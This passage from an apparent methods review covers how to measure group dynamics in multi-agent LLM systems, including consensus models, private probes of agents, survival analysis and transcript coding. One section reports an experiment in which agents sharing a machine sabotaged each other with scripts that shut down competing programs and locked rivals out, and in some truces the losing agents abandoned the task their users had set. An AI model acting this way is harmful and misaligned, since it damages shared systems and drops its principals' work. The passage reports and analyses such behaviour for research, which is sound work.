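where *F* and *U* are the sums of the current answers (+1 or −1) of the agent's friendly and unfriendly connections, *g* is the agent's own leaning on the question, and *σ* converts the total into a probability. The weights *a* and *b* come from fitting the model to observed rounds. Friendly connections pulled much harder than unfriendly ones pushed, which favours consensus. On mathematics questions, agents with the right answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one.

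Given only the opening opinions, the model predicted agents' answers over the eight rounds with 61% to 77% accuracy, depending on the language model and type of question. This measure gives equal weight to agents that change their answer and agents that keep it. Predicting that no agent would ever change its answer was 53% to 65% accurate.

El and colleagues also ran each set-up four times with the same question, agents and network. The four runs often differed in whether the initial majority held, weakened or reversed, so they judged the model by how well it predicted the share of each pattern across many communities. Its predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. The model can help estimate how many communities will switch sides, but it is much less reliable for predicting which ones.

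The magnet model also worked for a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That group answered each question only once, so the test does not show whether its runs were more repeatable than those of smaller groups.

### Whether larger groups are more predictable

The strongest evidence that size can make outcomes predictable comes from the word-matching game that Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used. Each pair chooses between two words, and each agent remembers only its last five meetings. When agents running on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size. The entropies follow from these shares:

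| Agents in the group | Groups that settle on "African" | Entropy of end states |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 3 | 59.9% | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 72.0% | 0.86 bits |
| 100 | 98.1% | 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 bits |

In a small group, a few chance matches can put one word into most agents' memories before the other word spreads. In a large group, chance leads in different parts of the group tend to cancel out, so the way agents respond to their memories determines the result. Flint and colleagues describe this using basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points from which a very large population moves towards a particular consensus. Chance can push a small group from one basin into another, but it rarely moves a large group that far.

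Group size can also affect whether a group overrides its members' own preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A test with five agents would have missed this reversal. But for two other pairs of words, large Llama groups often failed to settle on one word.

Larger groups are not always more predictable. Hashemi and colleagues' worlds had 720 agents each and still ended differently. In the 2006 music experiments, unpredictability stayed roughly level as more people joined, probably because everyone in a world saw the same running count, which started at zero. The first few choices therefore influenced all the later ones, and adding members was like making more draws from the same urn. In the word game, by contrast, no agent sees the whole population, and many pairs make their first choices before any word has spread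 widely.

A reservoir group that keeps a shared record is closer to the music worlds in this respect. Adding agents who read the record after the first figure is entered may not make the group's answer much more predictable. Asking all the agents for a figure before anyone sees the record would probably help more, because it is like starting the urn with more balls.

Tests of small groups can therefore make an outcome look like a matter of chance when a large group would reach it every time, or miss an outcome that appears only above a certain size. Flint and colleagues warn that current tests may overlook risks that arise only at particular sizes. The safest approach is to test a group at the size people will use. If that is too expensive, testing several smaller sizes at least shows whether the results are still changing as the group grows.

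Simulating a group sometimes takes less computation than running the models directly. Flint and colleagues measured how a single agent responds to every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models. This method was practical because an agent with two words and five remembered meetings has only 1,365 possible memories. Agents who exchange free text can have too many different histories to measure their response to each one, so a simulation of the reservoir group would first have to reduce its messages to a few categories.

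## Measuring change over the course of a run

Branching from saved runs shows when an outcome was settled. To see how the group reached that outcome, researchers need to know what each agent would answer at every stage, including those where it says nothing on the subject.

### Asking agents without disturbing the run

Suppose a researcher asks in the reservoir group's chat, after every round, what each agent thinks the daily use is. Each agent has to commit to a figure that the others read, and the question itself suggests that the figure is in doubt. Even a private question can affect people, because they remember what they answered. With AI agents, researchers can avoid this by questioning a copy. They copy agent 5's whole context, ask the copy, record its answer and delete the copy, so agent 5 continues the run with no record of the question.

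In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) used private probes of this kind. Ten agents discussed one factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of them acting as adversaries that kept asserting the same plausible false answer. When probed privately at the end, 0.6% of the ordinary agents gave the false answer with no adversaries, 44.8% with one, and 60.5% with three.

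Most of this spread did not show in the chat. With three adversaries, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When their private answer was false, they ignored the claim in the chat 37% of the time and hedged 21% of the time. Some of the resistance did not show in the chat either, since agents whose private answer was true rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

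If the copy of agent 5 answering a probe still has its tools, it may open the shared report when asked about daily use and give a better answer than agent 5 would have. Each copy's answer is also a single random draw, so estimating the probability of an answer requires several copies. If 12 of 20 copies say 65,000, the estimated probability is 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Huang's agents spoke in turn but answered probes only between rounds, so an agent could change its answer after speaking and before the probe. The researchers therefore compared what first speakers said with the probe before the round, and what last speakers said with the probe after it, and the results held.

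Hidden labels take less computing because they require no extra calls to the model. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, each reply contained a stance, a confidence level and a few sentences of reasoning, and the software passed on only the reasoning to the other agents. However, the agents wrote the stance first, which may have shaped the reasoning.

Recording private and public answers together makes it possible to estimate whether a correct minority will grow. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* does this with three rates. The withholding rate *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate *a* is how often such an agent also gives the majority's answer in private that round. The net correction rate *γ* is how often agents that face dissent switch from wrong to right, minus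 how often they switch from right to wrong. If almost every agent is wrong, the model multiplies the share of right agents in each round by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if *c*, the fraction of the time that agents withhold dissent, is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, this threshold is 0.375. The minority then grows by 14% a round if agents withhold dissent 20% of the time, and shrinks by 18% a round if they withhold it 60% of the time.

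### Position, spread and distance from the truth

Repeated answers can change in three ways: the group's average can move, the members can become more or less alike, and their answers can get closer to the truth or further from it. For numerical answers, a simple identity connects the three:

average squared error = (group mean − truth)² + variance among members.

Suppose five agents estimate the town's daily use in thousands of cubic metres, and the true figure is 50. The table shows their opening estimates and four ways the run could end.

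| | Estimates | Mean | Variance | Average squared error |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Start | 45, 50, 50, 55, 65 | 53 | 46 | 55 |
| All adopt the true figure | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All adopt the average | 53, 53, 53, 53, 53 | 53 | 0 | 9 |
| All adopt agent 3's figure | 65, 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 0 | 225 |
| Two agents move apart | 35, 50, 50, 50, 65 | 50 | 90 | 90 |

Variance falls from 46 to 0 in three of the endings, even though one of those groups ends exactly right and another ends further from the truth than it started. Falling variance therefore shows that the agents agree more, but not whether they are closer to the truth.

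People converge in the same way when there is no agreed truth to find. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025), groups of four rated actions in ten moral dilemmas privately, then jointly, then privately again. The variance of the private ratings fell from 5.9 before discussion to 3.4 after.

### Growth models and the consensus emergence model

A growth model describes how the average moves. For member *i* of group *j* at time *t*, where *t* is 0 at the first measurement,

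*y*ₜᵢⱼ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *u*₀ⱼ + *u*₁ⱼ*t* + *r*ᵢⱼ + *e*ₜᵢⱼ.

The average group starts at *b*₀ and changes by *b*₁ at each step. The *u* terms give each group its own starting point and slope. *r* is a member's lasting deviation from its group, and *e* is the deviation that remains at a given step. The standard model assumes that *e* has the same variance at every step, so it cannot represent members who become more alike.

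Lang, Bliese and de Voogt (2018), in *Modeling consensus emergence in groups using longitudinal multilevel methods*, dropped that assumption. In their consensus emergence model, the variance of *e* changes exponentially:

Var(*e*ₜᵢⱼ) = *σ*² exp(2*δt*).

If *δ* is negative, members draw closer to their group's line. If it is positive, they move apart, and if it is zero, their spread stays the same. The 2 in the formula puts *δ* on the scale of the standard deviation, so a *δ* of −0.05 means the standard deviation falls by about 5% per step.

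*The Emergence of Group Potency and Its Implications for Team Effectiveness* (Woodley, McLarnon and O'Neill, 2019) applied both models to 77 teams of engineering students. The 337 students rated their confidence in their team on a five-point scale after two, five and eight months. Average confidence started at 4.06 and fell by 0.07 per survey. The estimate of *δ* was −0.11, so by the formula the variance of *e* fell by about 36% between the first survey and the last, meaning that students agreed more about how confident to be. Teams that started out more confident later earned better grades, but the change in confidence did not predict grades.

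Mock juries show why agreement and truth need separate measures. Lang, Bliese and Adler, in *Opening the Black Box*, analysed 60 juries of eight people who had all watched the same robbery trial. On a scale from 0 (not guilty) to 100 (guilty), the variance of *e* fell from 643 to 172 over three measurements, with a *δ* of −0.33. Part of this fall may be because the third measurement used different questions. Opinion moved towards "not guilty" by an average of 7.4 points per step, but the slopes had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the slopes are normally distributed, about three juries in ten moved towards "guilty". Members were coming to agree within juries that were moving in opposite directions on the same evidence, so the juries cannot all have been getting closer to the truth.

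Computing the intraclass correlation (ICC) at each time point is not a reliable way to track consensus, because the ICC also depends on how much groups differ from one another. It can rise because members become more alike or because groups move further apart, and it can fall even while members converge. *Detecting Consensus Emergence in Organizational Multilevel Data*, by Lang, Bliese and Runge, gives an invented dataset in which the ICC drops from 0.11 to 0.02 although *δ* is −0.22, which indicates convergence within groups. The ICC drops because the groups also become more similar to one another.

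Agents' answers often fit the model poorly. For yes-or-no answers, the variance depends on the mean, and it falls from 0.25 to 0.09 whenever the share of "yes" moves from 50% to 90%. The model would count this fall as growing consensus, separate from the change in the mean, although they are the same change. Agents may also converge in one jump instead of gradually. *Statistical Aspects of Group Dynamics* (Baurne, 2025) replaces the model's exponential with flexible curves that can drop quickly and then level off. With only a few rounds, plotting the variance at each round is usually enough to show whether the exponential fits reasonably well.

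### Facts that drop out of a discussion

A group can also change when its agents stop mentioning facts they knew. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split the background to 710 moral disputes and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements. GPT-5 marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a "yes" or "no" position, and the agents then discussed the issue for three rounds. After each round, a language model listed the facts in each agent's reply. The table gives the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned in the last round, across three ways of connecting the agents.

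| Model | Moral disputes | News issues |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% to 47% | 27% to 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% to 78% | 62% to 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77% to 78% | 70% to 72% |

Almost all the facts appeared in the agents' statements before the discussion, but GPT-4.1 groups later stopped mentioning up to 72% of the critical ones. Anyone who reads only the final messages could therefore miss these facts. But an agent may leave out a fact because everyone has already heard it. Private probes could distinguish facts that agents no longer use from facts they just don't repeat. For example, researchers could ask a copy of each agent to list the evidence against its position.

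Wan and colleagues also report retention for individual agents, which fell much further, to between 12% and 39% of critical facts. This score is harder to interpret because it is the Jaccard similarity between the facts an agent started with and the facts in its latest reply, so adding facts learned from other agents lowers it. An agent that starts with four facts, repeats all four and adds four new ones scores 50%.

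### Comparing a group with the same agents alone

Agents' answers can change over ten rounds even if the agents never read each other's messages. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* therefore paired each group of 25 agents with a solo run. Both runs began with the same first-round replies, but in the solo run each agent then saw only its own previous text. The agents, which ran on three small open models, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration and the direction of national politics. A separate model scored each reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

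After ten rounds, the groups had less variance than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. But the solo agents had also lost 44% of their variance on average. In groups where every agent read every other, variance fell from 0.573 to 0.075, a drop of 0.498. When the same agents worked alone, it fell by 0.249, half as much, so without the solo runs the whole drop would have looked like an effect of discussion.

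Nearly all of the loss of diversity in solo runs came between the first two rounds. Only the first-round prompt included an instruction to match the strength of wording to an assigned stance, so part of the loss may come from the change of prompt. In groups, the average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, so the groups' additional loss was not a move towards compromise. In solo runs, the distance fell to 0.60. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, although each discussion had started with balanced sides. The questions have no agreed answer, so the lost diversity does not show that the groups became less accurate.

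### The Agent Stability Index

Some researchers want a single number they can use as a warning that a group is getting worse. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures in four categories. The paper rescales each measure so that 1 means perfect stability, but gives no formula for doing so.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning steps, calibration |
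| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools agents choose, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, messages needed to hand over a task, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions, and Rath counts a system as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

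Rath's evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows, in which task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. The simulation generated both the agents' behaviour and the correct answers, so these figures show what Rath's assumptions imply, not how real agents behave. The paper's list of limitations nevertheless refers to data from enterprise applications in financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months, which could lead readers to think Rath observed real systems.

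Some of the results are also circular. Drifting systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones. But the index includes the rate of human intervention, so low-scoring systems would tend to need more interventions even if the index predicted nothing else.

This kind of composite is hard to interpret because different changes can produce the same score. Each measure in the last category has a weight of about 0.067, so if the intervention measure fell to zero and everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93, far above the alarm threshold. If a group switched to a better set of tools, however, all three tool measures could fall to zero, lowering the index to 0.75. The index also counts agreement and consistency as stability, so, like the distance measures of drift, it can rate a group that settles on an error above one that corrects itself.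 The 12 measures may be useful separately, as signs of where to look in a transcript, but their weighted average does not distinguish drift from justified change.

### Time-to-event analysis

It is often most useful to measure how long a change takes. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* records the round in which a group's variance first falls to half its starting value. Among ordinary groups that reached this point, the average was round 2.84. When each agent first had to write a sentence about its role, such as nurse or accountant, the average was 3.64, less than one round later.

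These averages leave out the runs that had not halved their variance by round 10, which were 3 of the 108 ordinary runs and 24 of the 108 with the extra sentence. Counting each of these as round 11, the earliest it could have reached the halfway point, gives minimum averages of 3.1 and 5.3, so the delay is probably more than two rounds. The paper's significance tests do include these runs, counting them as later than all the others.

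Statisticians call such runs censored, which means that the event had not happened when observation stopped. Survival analysis uses the time for which researchers did observe them. At each time *k* when an event occurs, let *n*ₖ be the number of runs still under observation and without the event, and *d*ₖ the number in which it then occurs. The estimated share of runs that remain without the event is

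*S*(*t*) = ∏(1 − *d*ₖ/*n*ₖ),

where the product covers all event times up to *t*.

Suppose ten reservoir groups start with the wrong figure and have 60 minutes to correct it. One does so after 10 minutes, two after 20 and one after 40. Another group's run crashes after 25 minutes with the figure still wrong, and the other five never correct it. *S*, the estimated share of groups that still have the wrong figure, falls to 0.9 after 10 minutes, to 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 after 20, and to 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.58 after 40, where it stays for the rest of the hour. The four successful corrections took 22.5 minutes on average, but that average makes the groups look much better at correcting the error because it leaves out the six that didn't.

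The method assumes that a run's censoring is unrelated to its risk of the event. A fixed time limit meets this condition, but crashes may not, for example if runs tend to crash when agents flood each other with messages during a dispute.

Private probes can help explain the timing. The hazard is the risk that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Baurne describes joint models, in which the hazard depends on a quantity that researchers measure repeatedly:

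*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(*γm*(*t*)).

For the reservoir group, *m*(*t*) could be the number of agents that privately hold the wrong figure, and the event could be a unanimous wrong answer in the chat. If *γ* (not the correction rate here) were 0.7, each additional agent with the wrong figure would double the hazard. Private answers would then help predict a wrong consensus before it appeared in the chat.

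Runs may also end in several ways, and one ending rules out the others. Suppose 50 of 100 conflicts between agents end by force in the first hour, 25 end in a truce in the second, and 25 continue. The share that reach a truce within two hours is 25%. An analyst who treated the 50 forced endings as censored would get 50%, because 25 of the remaining 50 conflicts ended in a truce. That figure estimates the share that would reach a truce if nobody used force, assuming the first 50 conflicts would have gone like the rest. For competing endings, researchers should instead report the cumulative incidence, which is the share of all runs that have reached each ending by each time.

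### Anthropic's conflict experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that calls for this kind of analysis. Three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic observed 120 episodes per model for up to four hours each. Agents of every model came to assume that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage their work, for example with scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs.

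Anthropic classified a conflict as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. For Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and dozens of their conflicts were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

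With 120 independent episodes, the 95% interval around 98% is roughly 94% to 99.5%, so chance cannot explain the difference from the older models. The interval applies only to repeats of this one scenario. If every unsettled episode ran for the full four hours, the cumulative incidence of each outcome at any time is the share of the 120 episodes that have ended that way by then, and no special formula is needed.

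In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, locking the others out, but later restored their access and agreed to a truce. These episodes count as force if classified by their first settlement and as truce if classified by their last. A multi-state model includes both steps, with one hazard for moving from conflict to force and another for moving from force to truce. It would also account for timing, since a lockout after 30 minutes leaves the agent much more time to reverse it than one after three and a half hours.

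Episodes classed as truces can end quite differently. Some agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. A study of whether agents defer to people would have to count these endings separately. It would also need to measure the damage done before the truce, because the amount of sabotage can differ greatly between episodes with the same ending and duration.

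## Turning transcripts into data

Before researchers can count truces, corrections or adopted errors, a person or a language model has to read the transcripts and decide what belongs in each category. Researchers call this work coding and whoever does it a coder. Some facts need no judgement, such as whether code in Vaid's experiments passed the faulty test. Other passages are open to interpretation, so a study needs written rules and evidence that different coders apply them in the same way.

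### Choosing the unit

Messages are the easiest unit to count, because software records where each one starts and ends. But a message can accept one claim and reject another, so the claim is a better unit for tracking an error. An exchange, such as a question and its answer, shows whether agents respond to one another. The whole run is the right unit for an outcome such as wrong consensus. The choice of unit changes the measured error rate. If 3 of the 100 messages in a run state a wrong figure as fact, the error rate is 3% by message and 100% by run.

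The best-known scheme for human groups is Interaction Process Analysis, which the social psychologist Robert Bales published in 1950. Bales's unit was the act, the smallest piece of behaviour that an observer could classify, often a single sentence. Six of the 12 categories concern the task: giving or asking for information, opinions and suggestions. The other six concern relations between members, such as agreeing, disagreeing and showing tension. The scheme records what kind of act a member performs but not whether its content is true. A wrong figure and a correct one both count as giving information, so a study of error needs a second set of codes.

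Harold Guetzkow, also writing in 1950, distinguished agreement on units from agreement on categories. One coder may treat "Using 65,000 for now, needs checking" as a single unit while another splits it at the comma, which leaves them no common unit to compare. Guetzkow's index for units divides the difference between two coders' counts by the sum of those counts, so 110 units against 90 gives 0.10. The index can be 0 even when coders disagree, because both can find 100 units but draw the boundaries differently. Researchers usually settle the boundaries first, then have every coder categorise the same units.

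Language models have the same difficulty. In *STOP* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and human annotators gave the same main label to 88.9% of 463 passages. Most of the disagreements arose because the software had divided the text in a way that left two kinds of reasoning in one passage. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), the coders labeled whole sentences, so the researchers could not tell which words a coder had reacted to. They suggest having coders mark the exact words.

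### Writing a codebook and applying it

A codebook is a set of written rules that say which category a passage belongs to. A useful entry includes a definition and a near miss, which is a passage that looks as if it belongs but does not. A short codebook for the reservoir group might look like this:

| Code | Rule | Near miss |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Adopts | Treats the wrong figure as true, or relies on a result calculated from it, without expressing doubt | Quoting the figure in order to reject it |
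| Adopts provisionally | Uses the figure but says that it needs checking | Asking for a check without using the figure |
| Questions | Doubts the figure or asks about its source without using it | Asking what the figure means |
| Corrects | Gives the right figure or says that the wrong one is mistaken | Giving a different wrong figure |

Suppose agent 3 has posted its figure. Agent 2 replies that it is using 65,000 for now, which gives 83 days, but that the figure needs checking. Agent 5 agrees that the water lasts 83 days and concludes that the answer is no. Agent 4 writes that the shared report gives 50,000 and asks which edition agent 3 has.

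| Passage | Bales's category | Code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agent 2 calculates with 65,000 and asks for a check | Gives opinion | Adopts provisionally |
| Agent 5 accepts 83 days and answers no | Agrees | Adopts |
| Agent 4 reports the figure of 50,000 | Gives information | Corrects |
| Agent 4 asks which edition agent 3 has | Asks for information | Questions |

Agent 5 never mentions 65,000, so a coder who searched for that number would miss the clearest case of adoption. This is why the first rule includes the words "a result calculated from it". Coders usually find such gaps when they practise on spare transcripts, compare their labels and revise the rules. They should then stop revising and code new transcripts separately.

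Coders should not know which condition a run belongs to or how it ended. Knowing the outcome can change how they read a phrase like "needs checking", which may seem like an empty gesture if the group failed and healthy doubt if it succeeded. Coders can often recognize altered runs by the planted figure, but researchers can still hide which prompt or model the group had. When coders disagree, they can discuss the passage or ask a third person to decide. Researchers should calculate agreement from the coders' original labels, because the final labels no longer show how often they disagreed.

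### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of units to which two coders give the same label. It is misleading for rare categories. Suppose two coders look for corrections in 1,000 messages:

| | Coder B flags it | Coder B does not |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Coder A flags it | 10 | 10 |
| Coder A does not | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 messages, or 98%. But each flagged 2% of the messages, and two coders who flagged 2% at random would agree 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

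*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here it is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. If each coder had flagged 500 messages, with the same 20 disagreements, kappa would be 0.96. The low value is a fair warning, since half of the corrections that each coder found are missing from the other's list. A study should publish the four counts along with kappa, because they show where the disagreement lies.

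In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software faults, two reviewers accepted or rejected each of 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread. They agreed on 97.4%, but kappa was only 0.59. Their acceptance rates imply that one rejected 16 diagrams and the other 17, and that both rejected 10 of the same ones. The reviewers were also judging finished annotations, and people may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

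Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders and tolerates missing labels. It is

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the labels and paired them at random. In the example, *D*ₒ is 0.02 and *D*ₑ about 0.039, so alpha is also 0.49. Alpha can give partial credit on ordered scales. If coders date the start of an error, round 3 against round 4 is a smaller disagreement than round 3 against round 9. By a common convention, 0.8 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too low for even tentative conclusions.

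Both coefficients are imprecise when a category is rare, because they depend on a handful of flagged messages. Messages from the same run also tend to resemble one another, so researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole runs. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, because two coders who follow the same bad rule can agree perfectly.

### The MAST taxonomy

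In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a codebook that many later studies have used, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They began without fixed categories, read 150 traces (complete logs of runs) and grouped the problems they saw, an approach social scientists call grounded theory. They arrived at 14 categories in three families: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Three people coded 15 traces, revising the rules where they disagreed, and reached a kappa of 0.88.

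OpenAI's o1 model then coded a collection of 1,642 traces. Against the experts' labels, its accuracy was 94% and its kappa 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failure labels it assigned matched theirs. These numbers imply that an average category applied to about 16% of traces, so a coder that never reported a failure would have been about 84% accurate.

They also imply that o1 wrongly applied a category to about 3% of the traces that lacked it. At the same error rates, only about one in five of its labels would be right for a category that occurs in 1% of runs. The human kappa also needs some caution because it is based on only fifteen traces. The three coders had worked out the rules together, so newcomers with only the written codebook might agree less.

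Many users of MAST code only failed runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) did so and found 87.5% agreement on the main label for each run. This is not directly comparable with o1's 94%, which averages over many easy decisions that a category is absent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also coded successful runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, agents wrongly approved faulty output in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. A study of failed runs alone would have missed that this error distinguishes failure from success better with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-OSS-120B.

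Some group failures do not fit MAST's categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on the midpoint of their estimates, a failure for which it found only an approximate match. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which agents shared a workspace. Three categories, including loss of the conversation history, depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. MAST also has no category for accepting another agent's false claim, so Agent 5's message would count at most as a failure to verify.

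### Failures of communication

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on tasks such as medical questions, finance and programming. They built a taxonomy of communication failures from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Language models summarised each debate, proposed labels and grouped them under six headings, and people removed redundant labels.

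Three annotators then read 200 failed debates. They first described what had gone wrong without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels. This is a good test of coverage because the taxonomy could not influence their descriptions. When the annotators used the taxonomy, their sets of detailed labels had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.73. That measure does not correct for chance, and some labels were so common that annotators could agree by always applying them. For example, failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of all the failed debates.

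Pitre and colleagues also coded 500 debates that reached the right answer. They found reasoning errors in 35% of both the successful and the failed debates, but premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. They conclude that good groups differ from bad ones mainly in how well they recover from mistakes.

However, the failed and successful debates were coded differently. The model that coded failures was told that the debate had failed and had to produce three to eight tags, while the model that coded successes was not told the outcome and could return an empty list. Some labels also nearly restate the result, such as failure to recover, which can hardly apply to a group that ends with the right answer.

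In a separate part of the study, one model coded 304 debates without knowing their outcomes. The debates were paired by question, with one in each pair reaching the right answer and the other a wrong one. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. This does not contradict the earlier result outright, because pairing by question removes differences in difficulty and the model used a stricter definition. But a gap of 71% to 20% that nearly disappears under blind coding is weak evidence that premature consensus makes groups fail.

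### Finding the step that caused a failure

To repair a group of agents, researchers need to find where a run went wrong, a task called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method finds that step, and agent accuracy is how often it names the responsible agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues on logs from 127 systems, in which the best method had an agent accuracy of 53.5% and a step accuracy of 14.2%.

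Part of the difficulty was that those logs recorded what agents wrote but not what they had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete logs. Their standard method found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with full logs and 17% with outputs alone. Letting it rerun parts of a failed run raised this to 33%. Researchers should therefore save every agent input from the start, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the inputs afterwards.

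Which step counts as decisive also depends on the definition. Suppose agent 3 posts the wrong figure, and agent 2, whose job is to check figures, lets it pass. If the decisive step is the earliest harmful error, it is agent 3's. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it is agent 2's, because the group could still have recovered until the responsible checker missed the error. Using this written rule, their annotators agreed with an alpha of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step before discussing their answers.

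*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts judged every step of 289 logs, with no guidance on what a correct strategy would be. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one. The researchers argue that several explanations of a failure can be valid at once, and that models looked bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they ranked steps by how many experts had blamed them, most of the models they tested came much closer to that ranking than random choice did.

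When experts code logs without a shared rule, their disagreement may reflect several reasonable views or careless reading, and a study with one reading per expert can't distinguish the two. Asking each expert to code some logs twice would help, because an expert with a firm view should blame the same steps both times. Planting errors avoids part of the problem, since researchers then know where the error entered and can test a suspected step by changing it in a saved run.

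### Language models as coders

Large studies produce more material than people can read, which is why CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used models to search its evaluation logs for cheating. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this well. The steps, in order, are stating the purpose, organising the logs, reading some by hand, refining the question, and then building, validating and using an automatic coder.

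In their own example, a model scored unexpectedly low on security tasks, and a few transcripts suggested that it was refusing some of the tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others, so they wrote a codebook with four degrees of refusal for a model to apply. They recommend that the labeling model explain its reasoning and cite the relevant lines before giving a label, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. An "other" category can reveal problems that the codebook doesn't cover.

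A model coder may miss the same errors as the agents it judges, especially if it runs on the same model. Dubois and colleagues also warn that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. Using a coder from another developer helps, and so does giving it the correct answer. In the reservoir study, the coder should have the correct report.

Agreement between models is poor evidence of accuracy. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), models sorting the outcomes of scientific questions agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.6. Two humans, one of them an expert, reached only 0.17, and no model agreed reliably with a human. The model used as the study's judge matched the expert about as well as the other human did, so the main problem was the categories, which careful readers could not apply consistently. The paper recommends using fewer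 labels with checkable conditions and measuring agreement between humans before evaluating any model.

Small changes in instructions can also change the labels a model assigns. Pitre and colleagues had a model check debates for premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions, and the two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of debates (kappa = 0.62). Models can disagree even when the instructions are the same. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three additional judges received the same final responses, correct answers and definitions, but still differed over the causes of failure.

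The remedy is a validation sample that people code without seeing the model's labels, and it has to include passages the model did not flag. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) checked a sample of the logs that its automatic reader had flagged, which shows how many flags were false but not how many problems the automatic reader missed. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the model used for coding changes.

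### Correcting for a coder's mistakes

We can describe a coder's mistakes by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages (1%) contain a correction, and a model coder has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90 of the 100 real corrections and 495 of the other 9,900 messages. That makes 585 flagged messages, or 5.9% of the total, and about 15% of those flags are right. Reporting the flagged share as the rate of corrections would overstate the true rate almost sixfold.

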